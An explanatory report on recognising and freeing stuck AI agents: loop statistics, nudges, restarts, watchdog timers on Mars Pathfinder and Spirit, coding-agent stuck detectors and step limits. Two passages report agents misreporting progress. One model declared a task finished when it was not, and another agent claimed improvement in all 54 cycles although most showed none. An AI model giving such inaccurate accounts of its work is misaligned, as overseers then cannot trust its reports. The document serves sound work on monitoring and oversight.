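# When to interrupt a stuck autonomous agent and when to repair it internally

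## What a stuck agent is and how it can be freed

An autonomous agent pursues a task by repeatedly choosing an action, observing the result and choosing again. Most agents now in use consist of a language model connected to tools such as a file editor, a command line or a web browser. Such an agent can keep running and costing money long after it has stopped making progress. Its overseer can then intervene from outside, by stopping it, restarting it or sending it a message, or can change the model itself.

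Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test for a program that reads dates. The agent opens dates.py, edits one line and runs the test, which fails. It opens dates.py again, changes nothing, reruns the test and gets the same error. Forty steps later it is still alternating between the file and the test, and each step begins with some version of "Let me look at the file more carefully."

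The agent's reasoning, its actions and their results make up the *trajectory* of the run. The model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and produces them one at a time. Before each step, it reads its *context*, which is the developer's request plus as much of the trajectory as fits. By step forty, the context consists mostly of failed tests and rereadings of one file. The model's *weights* are billions of numbers that are set during training and stay the same from run to run. Its *activations* are the intermediate numbers it computes from the weights and the context to produce each new token. A message from the developer affects the activations only through the context and does not change the weights.

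### Stuck, slow, waiting, crashed or wrong

An agent is stuck when it is still running but has stopped making progress on its task and is unlikely to resume without a change. A slow agent is still making progress, perhaps through a test suite that takes an hour. A waiting agent has paused for something external, such as a person's approval, and will continue when that arrives. A crashed agent is no longer running. An agent can also finish with the wrong result. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes a simulated customer-service run in which a GPT model declared the job done when the customer's connection was at 27.5 megabits per second, although the task required at least 200. Freeing that agent would achieve nothing because it has already stopped, so somebody has to check the result instead.

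"Unlikely to resume" is the hard part of the definition because it requires a forecast. The *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026) tests whether models can get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links. Gemini 3 Pro looped in 13% of the easy tasks and recovered in 62% of those cases, so an overseer who stepped in at the first repeated page would mostly have interrupted runs that were going to recover. On the medium tasks, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B both looped 73% of the time, but Kimi K2 recovered in 29% of those cases and Llama in 17%. On the hard tasks, several models returned to the same page six or more times without solving the task.

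### Why activity does not show progress

Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026) write in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, a draft standard for reporting what agents are doing, that "a crashed or hung agent looks just like a slow one." The traditional solution is a heartbeat, a signal that a program sends at fixed intervals. Watchdog timers, which reset a computer when the expected signal fails to arrive, work the same way. Under the draft, a server marks an agent as unreachable after 2.5 intervals without a signal. This detects a crash but not the stuck coding agent above, whose process is still running normally.

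The draft therefore adds an optional counter, which the agent must raise whenever it completes a step of work. If the counter doesn't rise for too long while a task is supposed to be progressing, the server marks the agent as stalled. Tasks that await input or approval are exempt. This separates waiting from hanging fairly well, but a "step of work" includes any call to the model or to a tool, so the coding agent would raise its counter with every futile test run and never be marked as stalled.

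New text doesn't show that an agent is making progress. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) told two agents to answer each other's messages, and the exchange ran for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens with no end point.

An overseer cannot rely on an agent's own reports of progress. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, gave a frontier agent an open-ended task whose success only a hidden simulation of users could measure. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 work cycles, but in 56% of them the measured change was zero or negative. A separate model brought in as judge was also unreliable, as 44% of the cycles it accepted had made things worse. On another task, where success was visible in the work itself, the same judge's errors disappeared. The pilot was small, but the contrast suggests that a judge's accuracy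 depends more on what it can see than on how capable it is.

An overseer needs a progress signal, a measurement that changes only when the task advances. For the coding agent, the number of passing tests would work. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026), a design for long-running scientific agents, uses a fingerprint of the project's files, which changes only if the files do. When an agent repeats an identical turn and the fingerprint stays the same, the system warns at three repeats and aborts the run at six. When the turns differ but the files still do not change, the system only issues a notice every fifteen turns, since the agent may be reading or waiting for a long job. The fingerprint is still only a proxy for progress, because an agent can keep changing it by editing a line back and forth.

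### How often agents get stuck

The most explicit definitions come from the *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), a project of government AI institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In its cybersecurity part, testers gave two openly released models, labelled E and F, hacking puzzles in which the agent must find a hidden string. Each model had ten attempts per puzzle, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Analysts then searched the trajectories for two patterns.

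*Repetitive action* meant calling the same tool with the same arguments for three or more consecutive turns. It occurred in 12.4% of Model F's samples and 28.9% of Model E's. *Stagnant reasoning* meant that two consecutive reasoning steps had a Jaccard similarity above 75%. Jaccard similarity is the number of items, usually words, that two texts share, divided by the number that occur in either. The rates were 3.6% for F and 55.3% for E. In one run, the agent wrote at turn 71 that it was giving up because the system did not respond, then wrote the same thing at turn 72.

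Model E repeated itself more than Model F but also solved more of the easier puzzles (67.5% of attempts against 56.5%), so these figures should not be read as a ranking. Model F abandoned about 40% of its failed runs, while E abandoned fewer than 10%, and an agent that quits early has less time to repeat itself. The definitions also miss some stuck agents. The invented coding agent alternates between two calls, so it never makes the same call three times in a row and would not count as repetitive.

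*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a repeat of an earlier call with the same arguments and the same result. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, looped in 29.0% of its tasks on CodeGym, a set of long tool-use problems, and in 57.3% when it had to summarise its older history to save space. Stronger models loop too. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the runs that contained a loop and 12% of those that did not, though hard tasks probably cause both the loops and the failures.

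Reviewers in *Pairing Matters* (2026) sorted 1,100 failed coding runs by type of failure. The largest group was "no-progress loop or budget exhaustion", with 386 runs (35.1%), just ahead of wrong or incomplete fixes, with 362. Some of those 386 agents may have run out of steps while still making progress, so the share that was actually stuck is likely lower.

### Four causes that call for different remedies

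The coding agent's forty wasted steps could have any of four causes, and its action log would look much the same for each.

A stuck agent may be in a self-sustaining loop. Repeated text in the context makes further repetition more likely, so the behaviour can continue after its original cause is gone. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that had to count clusters of servers on a grid. It ran the same search three times without marking the server it had found as visited, so the search kept returning that server. The loop ended once the agent marked the server as visited. The remedy in such a case is to break the pattern, since the agent already has the ability and tools to continue.

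Or the context may hold a bad plan. For example, the agent may have concluded at step three that the fault was in dates.py, when it is in a settings file, and every later step builds on that conclusion. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) describes the same problem in ordinary chats, where an early misreading stays in the context and biases later answers towards it; leaving out the model's earlier replies recovers much of the lost accuracy.

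*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models how failed attempts affect later ones. If a task needs T tool calls to all succeed and each call fails with probability ε, the attempt succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^T. The model uses a low error rate, ε₀, for a clean context and a higher one, ε₁, for a context that still contains a failed attempt. According to *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a fit to real software bugs put ε₁ at 7.1 times ε₀. With ten calls and an assumed ε₀ of 2%, a clean attempt would succeed 82% of the time and a contaminated one 22%. This is a strong argument for starting with a fresh context, at least when the old one contains nothing worth keeping.

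A broken tool or environment keeps an agent stuck until someone repairs the setup or the agent finds a way around it. If the test runs against an old installed copy of the program, for example, no edit to dates.py can make it pass, however clever the message or capable the model. The testers of the International Network found that one puzzle's instructions referred to encrypt.py as encrypt.txt, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Those percentages overstate how many failures the faults caused, because a fault can appear in a run without causing its failure, and the puzzles could still be solved in other ways.

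Finally, the agent may lack the knowledge or ability the task requires. More time rarely helps. Model E reached its token limit in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder puzzles, and doubling the limit to five million tokens produced almost no extra solutions. Somebody has to supply the missing fact, hand the task to a stronger model or a person, train the model further, or end the run.

*Failure as a Process* (2026) gives a rough idea of which causes are most common. It traces 1,184 failed runs of command-line coding agents to their decisive errors: 57.9% were epistemic, such as acting on an unchecked assumption, 32.8% came from missing competence, and 9.4% came from the environment. The classification covers all kinds of failure and has no separate category for loops, so the proportions may not apply to stuck agents. Still, it makes sense to look for a false premise first.

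### Intervening from outside

External interruptions do not change the model. The mildest is a *nudge*, a short corrective message added to the context while the agent keeps working. In *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), the harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) checks for repeated failures and for rereading without an edit. When a command fails twice in the same way, the harness adds a message that identifies the repeated failure and instructs the model to take a different action. The check uses fixed rules and no model tokens.

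A *check-in* is a required pause at which the agent reports its progress or its overseer measures it. Measurement is more valuable because models can misjudge how far they have got. When Wang and colleagues asked models to label the stage their task had reached, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 87% of the time before acting and after completion, but only 6–12% of the time in the middle. The newer GPT-6 Astra labelled every mid-task stage correctly when a formatting problem was ignored, but recognised only 48% of finished tasks as finished.

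With a *context rewrite*, the overseer deletes, corrects or summarises part of what the model reads. This can remove both a bad plan and the repetitions that feed a loop, but it can also remove the diagnosis along with the error, as *Feedback That Backfires* points out. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) took 319 unfinished tasks in which an agent had already saved a wrong value, and had other models continue them with different versions of the history. Cleaning the history hurts if the wrong value is still in place, because the model no longer has the record that would lead it to the mistake.

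A *restart* begins the task again with a fresh context, so it carries the same danger unless the overseer also restores the files. A *stop* ends the run, which is the surest way to limit the cost but leaves the task undone.

### Changing the choice of tokens, or the model

Temperature and repetition penalties sit between the external and the internal methods. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) lists both under decoding, the step at which software picks a token from the model's output. The model gives each possible next token a score z, and the software picks a token with a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If two candidates score 2 and 0, the probability of picking the first is 98% at a temperature of 0.5, 88% at 1 and 73% at 2. A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Neither setting changes the weights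 or the way the model computes its scores. More variety does not always help. When the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, the number of distinct tool messages from Model E rose by 142%, but its average score fell by 39%.

Internal repairs change the model's activations or weights. *Activation steering* adds a direction, a list of numbers associated with some behaviour, to the activations while the model runs. A *weight edit* changes selected weights without training. *Retraining* adjusts the weights using further examples.

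| Intervention | How long it lasts | Can the overseer undo it? | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge | While the message stays in the context | Yes, by deleting the message | Writing to the context |
| Check-in | The length of the pause | Nothing to undo | Pausing the run; a progress signal |
| Context rewrite | The rest of the run | Only with a copy of the old context | Reading and writing the context |
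| Restart | The whole new run | Only with a saved copy of the old run | Control of the process, ideally of the files too |
| Stop | For good, unless someone resumes the run | Only with a saved copy of the run | Control of the process |
| Temperature, repetition penalty | While the setting stays in force | Yes, at once | Decoding settings, which some hosted services expose |
| Activation steering | While the addition is switched on | Yes, at once | The model's internals as it runs |
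| Weight edit | Every later run | Yes, with a copy of the old weights | Writing to the weights |
| Retraining | Every later run | Yes, with a copy of the old weights | The weights or a provider's training service, plus data and computing power |

"Undo" in the table refers to the intervention alone. An email that the agent sent after a bad nudge stays sent.

Chen and colleagues tried both kinds of remedy on Qwen3-8B, which had a loop rate of 57.3%. A blocker that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result lowered the rate to 46.7%, and asking the agent to reflect when stuck lowered it to 55.3%. Retraining the model to prefer actions that break loops lowered it to 6.1%. Each training example came from the agent's own runs and paired a looping action with the first later action that broke the loop. The blocker did not reduce the model's underlying tendency to repeat calls, since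 the model still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker.

After retraining, the smallest model used a third as many steps but solved 25.9% of its tasks, barely more than the 25.1% it had solved before. The same treatment raised success by about seven percentage points in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions. Plausibly, the smallest model often looped on problems it could not have solved anyway, in which case curing the loop mainly shortened its failed attempts.

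## Watchdog resets on two Mars missions

Engineers were restarting stuck computers automatically long before language models existed. They usually do this with a watchdog timer. *Proper Watchdog Timer Use* (2014), a guide for designers of safety-critical systems, cites a survey from 1970 as an early reference. Automatic resets kept Mars Pathfinder working in 1997 but trapped the rover Spirit in a loop in 2004, and the engineers who repaired the two spacecraft explained why in detail.

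### How a watchdog timer works

A watchdog timer counts down from a fixed value. While the software is running normally, it signals the timer at regular intervals, and each signal restarts the countdown. If the software hangs, the signals stop, the countdown reaches zero and the timer resets the computer.

The difficulty is choosing which part of the software sends the signal. According to *Top Two Mistakes with Watchdog Timers* (2010), the worst mistake is to have no watchdog, and the next worst is to let a timer interrupt send the signal. An interrupt is a hardware event that makes the processor pause its current work to run a short routine. Suppose the watchdog resets the computer after 250 milliseconds without a signal, and a hardware clock triggers an interrupt every 200 milliseconds to send one. If the main program hangs, the interrupt routine still sends the signal, so the counter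 never falls below 50 milliseconds and the watchdog never resets the computer.

Many of these computers run several programs, or *tasks*, that take turns on one processor, and any of them can die while the rest keep running. *Proper Watchdog Timer Use* therefore calls for every task to contribute to the signal. Monitoring only the lowest-priority task can miss a dead high-priority task, which uses no processor time and so leaves more for the low-priority one. Some designers do this on the theory that the lowest-priority task runs only when all the others have had their turn.

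Ganssle (2011), in *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems*, describes a way to check every task. Each task adds one to its own counter whenever it runs. A separate monitoring task, the only one allowed to signal the watchdog, inspects the counters at intervals. If it inspects them once a second, a task that starts every 50 milliseconds should have a count of about 20. Developers find the normal minimum and maximum for each task by recording the counts during a long test. When a count falls outside its range, the monitoring task withholds the signal and the watchdog resets the computer.

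The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which built both Mars craft for NASA, uses a related design in its F Prime flight software. NASA JPL's *Health Monitoring Functionality* describes a health component that sends each monitored component a number and waits for the same number back. A late reply produces a warning, and a longer delay produces a fatal error. NASA JPL's *Svc::Health Component* requires the health component to signal the hardware watchdog only while all replies arrive on time.

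A crashed program can also get stuck in a short loop that signals the watchdog thousands of times a second. An ordinary timer would accept those signals. A *windowed watchdog*, the subject of Analog Devices' *Windowed Watchdog Enhances µP Supervisors*, treats a signal that comes too soon or too late as a fault. On one chip that Ganssle describes, the signal must arrive in the last quarter of the countdown.

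All these designs check whether software is running on time, but not whether its work is any good. Ganssle notes that a watchdog will miss a program that runs on schedule with corrupt data, unless the data badly disrupts its timing. The coding agent stuck on dates.py would also pass these timing checks.

A watchdog also has to act before the damage is done. Ganssle's example is Clementine, a probe that had spent two months mapping the Moon and was due to visit an asteroid. On 7 May 1994 its computer hung and, while hung, apparently fired one or more thrusters. The designers had set a time limit on thruster firings, but they had put it in the same software that hung. Controllers sent software resets for 20 minutes without effect before a hardware reset brought the computer back. By then almost all the fuel was gone, and the team had to abandon the asteroid visit. The processor had a built-in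 watchdog, but the project had left it unused over the objections of its lead software designer.

### Pathfinder: a low-priority task and a missed deadline

Mars Pathfinder landed on 4 July 1997 and sent its last data on 27 September, according to NASA's fact sheet *Mars Pathfinder*. Within days of the landing, its computer began to reset itself. The Associated Press article *Pathfinder Computer Takes A Little Break* reported that a reset early on 14 July was the second in just over three days and had interrupted the transmission of a panorama. A caption in Aviation Week's *Pathfinder Team* later put the number of resets at three.

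Glenn Reeves, who led the spacecraft's software team, explained the cause in *What really happened on Mars?* (1997). Pathfinder had a single processor, which always ran the highest-priority task that was ready. The computer exchanged data with its instruments eight times a second. A high-priority *distribution task* passed on the incoming data. A *scheduling task* with even higher priority then checked that the distribution task had finished and prepared the next exchange. A low-priority *weather task* handled the meteorological readings.

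The distribution and weather tasks sometimes needed the same internal list. To stop them from using it at once, the operating system protected the list with a *lock*, which only one task can hold at a time. The fault developed in five steps:

1. The weather task took the lock.
2. Before it could release the lock, several medium-priority tasks became ready and took over the processor.
3. The distribution task started, tried to send new readings to the weather task and found the lock taken, so it had to wait.
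4. The medium-priority tasks resumed. They had no need of the lock, but they outranked the weather task, which therefore could not run and release it.
5. The scheduling task woke up, found that the distribution task had not finished and declared an error, which reset the computer.

Engineers call this *priority inversion* because medium-priority tasks end up delaying a high-priority one. Nothing had crashed and the processor stayed busy, so a watchdog that took its signal from an interrupt would have detected nothing. Ganssle credits "a reliable watchdog" with saving the mission, but the reset came from the scheduling task's deadline check rather than from a countdown timer. That check worked because it tested whether a particular piece of work was complete, which is much closer to a progress signal than a heartbeat is.

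The reset restarted all the hardware and software, which released the lock. It also cancelled the rest of that day's commands, and the spacecraft did not complete those activities until the next day. Jones (1997), in the widely copied summary *What really happened on Mars Rover Pathfinder*, says that each reset lost data. But Reeves, who had first-hand knowledge, writes that data already collected survived as long as the memory kept its power, and the Associated Press also reported that no data was lost. The resets' main harm was lost time on a mission that lasted less than three months. In the plan it posted for the rover's ninth Martian day, between the first two resets, NASA (1997) predicted no science images or chemical measurements.

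Controllers first responded by scheduling activities one after another instead of together. This made the fault less likely by reducing the load on the processor, but did not remove its cause.

To find the cause, the team repeatedly ran the same activities on the ground. The flight software included a tool that logged the operating system's activity. It produced too much data to send from Mars, but the team could use it in the laboratory, and the scheduling task already contained code to save the log when this error occurred. Reeves later wrote in *Priority Inversion* that the team reproduced the fault, diagnosed it and identified the most likely fix in less than 18 hours.

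The fix was to turn on *priority inheritance*, which temporarily gives a task holding a lock the priority of the most urgent task waiting for that lock. At step 4, the weather task would have outranked the medium-priority tasks, finished with the list and released the lock. The distribution task could then have met its deadline.

The fix changed only one setting, but that setting applied to every lock of the same kind that the software created afterwards. Wind River, which supplied the operating system, had left the setting off to improve performance. Reeves's team asked Wind River to analyse the side effects and tested the change extensively. The team then sent Pathfinder the differences between the old and new software, and a program on board applied them, which corrected the problem.

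The team had seen the fault before the landing but couldn't reproduce it, and gave it low priority, partly because they knew the computer would reset and recover. "We had our priorities right," Reeves writes, and the outcome supports this, since the landing software mattered more and the resets did protect the mission. But a reliable reset also makes it easier to leave a known fault unfixed. Ganssle describes a product that gradually responded more slowly to its users. Its processor was crashing up to several thousand times a second, and the watchdog restarted it each time without any visible sign. *Proper Watchdog Timer Use* therefore tells engineers to record and investigate every reset in testing.

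### Spirit: a fault that came back at every start-up

Spirit landed on 4 January 2004. On 21 January, its eighteenth Martian day, or *sol*, it stopped sending usable data. *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly* (Reeves and Neilson, 2005) reconstructs what happened.

The rover stored its scientific data in *flash memory*, which keeps its contents when the power is off. Each time the computer started, the software read the flash memory and built a map of its files in working memory. Because of a design flaw in the commercial file software, the map kept an entry for every deleted file until a new file reused it, so deleting files did not shrink the map, and its size depended on the largest number of files each directory had ever held.

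Two wrong settings turned this flaw into a failure. One let the map grow until it used up all the free working memory. The other made the operating system silently suspend a task that tried to allocate more memory when none was left, instead of returning an error. Spirit also had a health monitor that reset the computer when it found a suspended task.

On sol 18, a test of a mirror motor created many new files. The map ran out of memory, the operating system suspended the task that was saving the files, and the health monitor reset the computer. The reset emptied the working memory, but the software read the same flash memory and rebuilt the same oversized map, so the next attempt to create a file failed in the same way. The rover reset three times on sol 18 and probably entered a continuous loop of resets early on sol 19.

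The designers had prepared for repeated resets. To give controllers time to intervene, the software waited 15 minutes before the first reset, 15 before the second and an hour before the third, then repeated the pattern, for an average of about two resets an hour. Successive restarts also alternated between stored copies of the flight software, in case one was damaged. Changing copies didn't help because each copy read the same flash memory. But since the rover failed with all of them, the engineers could infer that a damaged copy probably wasn't the cause.

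Meanwhile, the loop was draining the battery. The suspended task held a lock on the file system, and the shutdown procedure needed that lock before it could turn the computer off for the night. The procedure had no time limit for waiting, so Spirit stayed on. Before dawn on sol 21, a protective circuit disconnected the batteries, and the rover stayed off until the Sun reached its solar panels.

By then the team had worked out that the software was not reading files from flash memory. For more than two and a half hours that morning, the team repeatedly sent a command for "crippled mode". The hardware processed this command without the software and set a marker that the software checked when it started. With the marker set, the software ignored the flash memory and created an empty file system in working memory under the same name. The map of an empty file system is small, so the start-up succeeded.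 The team could then turn the rover off, about twelve hours before its twin, Opportunity, was due to land.

Crippled mode bypassed the fault without repairing it. The marker disappeared whenever the power went off, so the team had to resend the command every morning. The substitute file system had a tenth of the capacity and lost its contents overnight.

On sol 27, the team deleted many obsolete files left over from the software Spirit had carried at launch, along with their directories. Removing a whole directory also removed its entries for deleted files, which shrank the map, and Spirit started normally. But the failed accesses and resets had corrupted some of the stored data, so on sol 32 the team cleared all of the flash memory in small pieces, checking after each one that both copies of the flight software were still intact, and then formatted it. Normal science resumed on sol 33.

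The stored data was now clean, but the flawed file software would eventually have filled the memory again. An update in April 2004 made the rover remove the entries for deleted files at every start-up, before it built the map. The update also made the software enter crippled mode automatically after several resets, and it limited how long the shutdown procedure would wait.

The update still didn't limit how much memory the map could take, although Reeves and Neilson call such a limit the correct solution. Adding one would have been simple, but it might have exposed untested behaviour, and testing it would have delayed the update for a rover with a limited life. Instead, controllers watched the free memory, with instructions to stop all activities if it fell to 800 kilobytes. Data from one of the project's rehearsals had already shown free memory shrinking, but nobody had analysed it.

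### What survives a restart

A reset clears temporary state, such as a held lock or the contents of working memory. If radiation has flipped a bit in working memory, a reset may be enough to fix the problem. A fault in the code or in stored data remains after the reset.

On Pathfinder, a reset released the held lock but left in place the setting that had let it block the distribution task. The computer could then run for days, until weather readings again coincided with a heavy load. Spirit's reset removed the oversized map, but the rover rebuilt it from files it had kept, so the fault returned within minutes. When a failure returns soon after a reset, it suggests that the restarted system is reading the cause back in.

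The same can happen to a language-model agent. Suppose the coding agent has written in its notes file that the fault is in dates.py, and its overseer restarts it with an empty context. The agent reads its notes, accepts the old diagnosis and goes back to editing the wrong file. Like Spirit's flash memory, the notes carry the problem through the restart, so another restart will probably lead to the same result.

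Spirit's recovery suggests a better procedure. The overseer can start the agent without its notes, check that it makes progress, and then correct or delete the faulty entry. The harness could also leave out the notes automatically after several restarts have failed in the same way, much as Spirit's updated software could avoid the rover's flash memory. Leaving out the notes also deprives the agent of the correct ones, so it may have to repeat work.

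The comparison is much weaker for permanent repair. Pathfinder's engineers could read their code, run the same software on Earth, reproduce the fault and explain why changing one setting would remove it. Even then, they worried about what else the setting would affect. A developer can save a language model's entire input, but the model's weights contain no readable line that makes it return to dates.py. Researchers can edit the weights, but they have much less basis for predicting the side effects.

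Language models also usually choose tokens with some randomness, so the same agent may take a different path after a restart even if nobody has repaired anything. Spirit, by contrast, rebuilt the same map from the same files every time it restarted. A restart is therefore more worth trying on an agent than it was on Spirit, but one successful run is weaker evidence that the fault is gone.

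## Step limits, timeouts and loop detectors in coding agents

The software around a coding agent can run automatic checks much like those that reset the two spacecraft. It can count the agent's steps, time the gaps between signs of progress or look for repetition, all without a second model. Recognising when a busy agent is stuck is harder, and so is knowing whether a restart will help.

### The OpenHands stuck detector

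OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents, includes a stuck detector that runs by default. It checks the agent's history for five patterns.

| Rule | When it fires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated action | The same action produces the same observation four times | Listing the same directory over and over |
| Repeated error | The same action ends in an error three times | Opening a file that does not exist |
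| Monologue | The agent sends three messages in a row without user input or meaningful progress | Announcing three times that it is about to start |
| Alternation | Two pairs of action and observation alternate for six cycles | Reading dates.py, running the test, reading dates.py again |
| Context-window errors | The context repeatedly exceeds the length the model can read | Shortening the history again and again without making it fit |

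The documentation illustrates the first rule with an agent told to run ls, which lists a directory's files, five times in a row. After the fourth identical result, the detector flags the conversation as stuck. The OpenHands programming reference lists "stuck" as a final status, like "finished" and "error", so the run ends unless the developer's own program takes corrective action. Developers can change the thresholds of the first four rules and separately limit the number of iterations per run.

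The detector searches only the history since the last user message, so any message restarts the count. This makes sense if the user has just supplied a missing fact, but an overseer who typed "keep going" after every third step would prevent the repeated-action rule from ever triggering.

The alternation rule would stop the agent that goes back and forth between dates.py and a failing test well before its fortieth step, but only if the agent used the same words each time. This is because the detector compares the thought that accompanies an action as well as the tool and its input. Suppose the agent opens the same file three times, writing first "Let me look at the file more carefully", then "I should reread the parsing code", then "Perhaps I missed something in dates.py". No two of these actions match, so the detector misses the loop even though the agent has learned nothing new.

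Such runs seem to be common. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) also describes the government institutes' hacking tests, in which at least 26.4% of Model E's samples contained stagnant reasoning without three identical calls in a row. Some of those agents may have recovered.

A detector can avoid this by ignoring the agent's thoughts, so that rewording them has no effect. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a detector that computes a fingerprint from each call's tool name and arguments, keeps the 20 most recent fingerprints and catches a loop within three repetitions. But the fingerprint also leaves out the call's result, so an agent that reruns the same test after each useful edit can look stuck. To allow for such mistakes, the system offers a choice between "Allow", which lets the call through once, and "Break", which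 adds a message with guidance to the conversation.

A loop detector can also compare the meanings of steps. Roitman suggests representing each step's meaning as a list of numbers and flagging consecutive steps whose cosine similarity is above 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. This should catch many rewordings, but it could also flag an agent that is correctly making the same small change in twenty files. Roitman also recommends tracking a task-specific measure of progress, such as the number of passing tests or the number of lines changed, though only the number of passing tests would reliably expose the agent stuck on dates.py.

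Every repetition rule also risks stopping an agent that isn't stuck. An agent that checks four times whether a long build has finished, and gets "still running" each time, matches the repeated-action rule although it is only waiting. Chen and colleagues, who count a single repeated call with the same result as a loop, found that, averaged across six models, 59.5% of looping runs failed, compared with 33.4% of other runs. About four in ten runs with a repeat therefore still succeeded, which is a good reason to wait for a third or fourth repetition before stopping the agent.

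### Limits on steps and on time without progress

A limit on total steps requires no definition of progress, and it guarantees that the run will end. Designers set very different limits. *CodeClash* (2025), a coding benchmark, allows 30 turns and one dollar for each round of editing. Models almost never reach the cost limit, but some often use up their turns. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues, 2026) allowed 250 steps and two hours for each task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

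A step limit can cause failures if the agent doesn't know how many steps it has left. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) allowed agents 120 commands and displayed the number used after each one. Without that display, agents tended to use all their commands exploring and submit nothing.

Step counts are also a weak guide to which runs will fail, because failing runs tend to be longer but many successful runs are long too. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3.6-27B. A step limit set to stop about 5% of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded caught 19.8% of the failing runs and saved 11.4% of the tokens. A small monitoring model that read the issue and the agent's last eight steps caught 30.5% and saved 20.4%. Even when the step limit was strict enough to stop about 25% of the successful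 runs, it caught only 50.9% of the failures.

A no-progress timeout, like a hardware watchdog, restarts its countdown whenever it receives a signal of progress, so a long run can continue as long as it keeps advancing. The cloud provider Cloudflare documents such a timeout in Think, its software for building agents. Think uses it when trying to recover an interrupted reply, for instance after a server shuts down or the model's output stalls. By default, Think gives up after five minutes or ten attempts without progress, but it doesn't limit the recovery's total duration.

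Progress here appears to mean new text or tool activity, which a stuck agent can produce indefinitely. Cloudflare therefore offers another limit, off by default, on total output during a recovery. Developers can also add their own rule, such as a maximum spend, which Think checks from the second attempt onwards.

The table compares a step limit with two general no-progress timeouts for four imaginary agents.

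| Agent | 50 steps in total | Five minutes without new output | Five minutes without another passing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advances steadily for 200 steps | Stopped at step 50 | Continues | Continues if tests keep passing often enough |
| Hangs while waiting for a tool | Never stopped, because it takes no more steps | Stopped | Stopped |
| Alternates between dates.py and the test | Stopped at step 50 | Continues | Stopped |
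| Runs a silent test suite for an hour | Continues | Stopped by mistake | Stopped by mistake |

No single column is right for all four. A reasonable combination is a timeout tied to passing tests, an exemption for commands that the overseer expects to be slow, and a generous limit on total steps or cost in case the other two fail.

### Agent programs with no effective limit

A limit only helps if it covers the loop that doesn't stop. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for programs with loops that no limit covers. Their tool, IAL-Scan (for "infinite agentic loops"), reads a program's source code without running it. It maps how the output of a model or tool can trigger another call, and finds the paths that lead back to where they started. It then checks whether each of these cycles can repeat something costly and whether a firm limit on steps, retries or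 time applies to it. An instruction to continue until the model stops requesting tools doesn't count as a limit, because the model may never stop.

The researchers applied IAL-Scan to 6,549 Python agent projects from GitHub. The code analysis produced 340 candidates, and a language model reduced them to 74. Two of the researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed 68 faults in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. In the six false alarms, the program had an effective limit that was hard to trace, such as a default setting of the underlying framework.

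The 47 projects make up 0.7% of the sample, but the true share is probably higher. IAL-Scan supports only eight frameworks, and when the researchers checked what two other methods had flagged, they found seven faults it had missed. The 47 projects *could* run without end, but many may never have done so.

The most common fault was retrying without a limit (17 cases), followed by unlimited tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no maximum number of turns (14). An example assistant published by NVIDIA has the first fault. If its model returns an empty answer, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output." to the context and calls the model again. Nothing limits the number of retries, so if the model keeps returning empty answers, the context and the bill keep growing.

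Some limits are in the wrong place. For example, a cap on an inner agent's turns does not stop an outer loop from starting that agent again. Hou and colleagues want frameworks to limit the whole cycle by default. That would contain the cost, but it would not detect an agent that makes no progress within its limits. IAL-Scan deliberately excludes such cases because they cannot be seen in the code.

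### When a cutoff and a restart save time

After a limit ends a run, the overseer can start another. Whether this saves time depends on how running times vary across attempts.

Suppose the overseer stops every attempt that has not finished after t minutes, and each restart costs c minutes. Let T be the time an attempt would take if left alone, and F(t) the probability that it finishes within t minutes. Each attempt uses min(T, t) minutes, meaning the smaller of T and t. With probability 1 − F(t) it doesn't finish, in which case the overseer pays c and is back at the beginning. If M is the expected total time and E stands for an average, then

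M = E[min(T, t)] + (1 − F(t)) × (c + M).

Collecting the terms with M on the left gives

M = (E[min(T, t)] + c(1 − F(t))) / F(t).

If 70% of attempts take 10 minutes and 30% take 200, the mean time to finish without a cutoff is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 200 = 67 minutes. With a cutoff at 10 minutes and a restart that takes 5, every attempt uses 10 minutes and 70% of them finish, so the mean falls to (10 + 5 × 0.3) / 0.7, or about 16.4 minutes. The cutoff saves time as long as a restart takes less than 123 minutes.

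Setting the cutoff too late is much safer than setting it too early. A 20-minute cutoff raises the mean only to 20.7, but with a 9-minute cutoff no attempt finishes.

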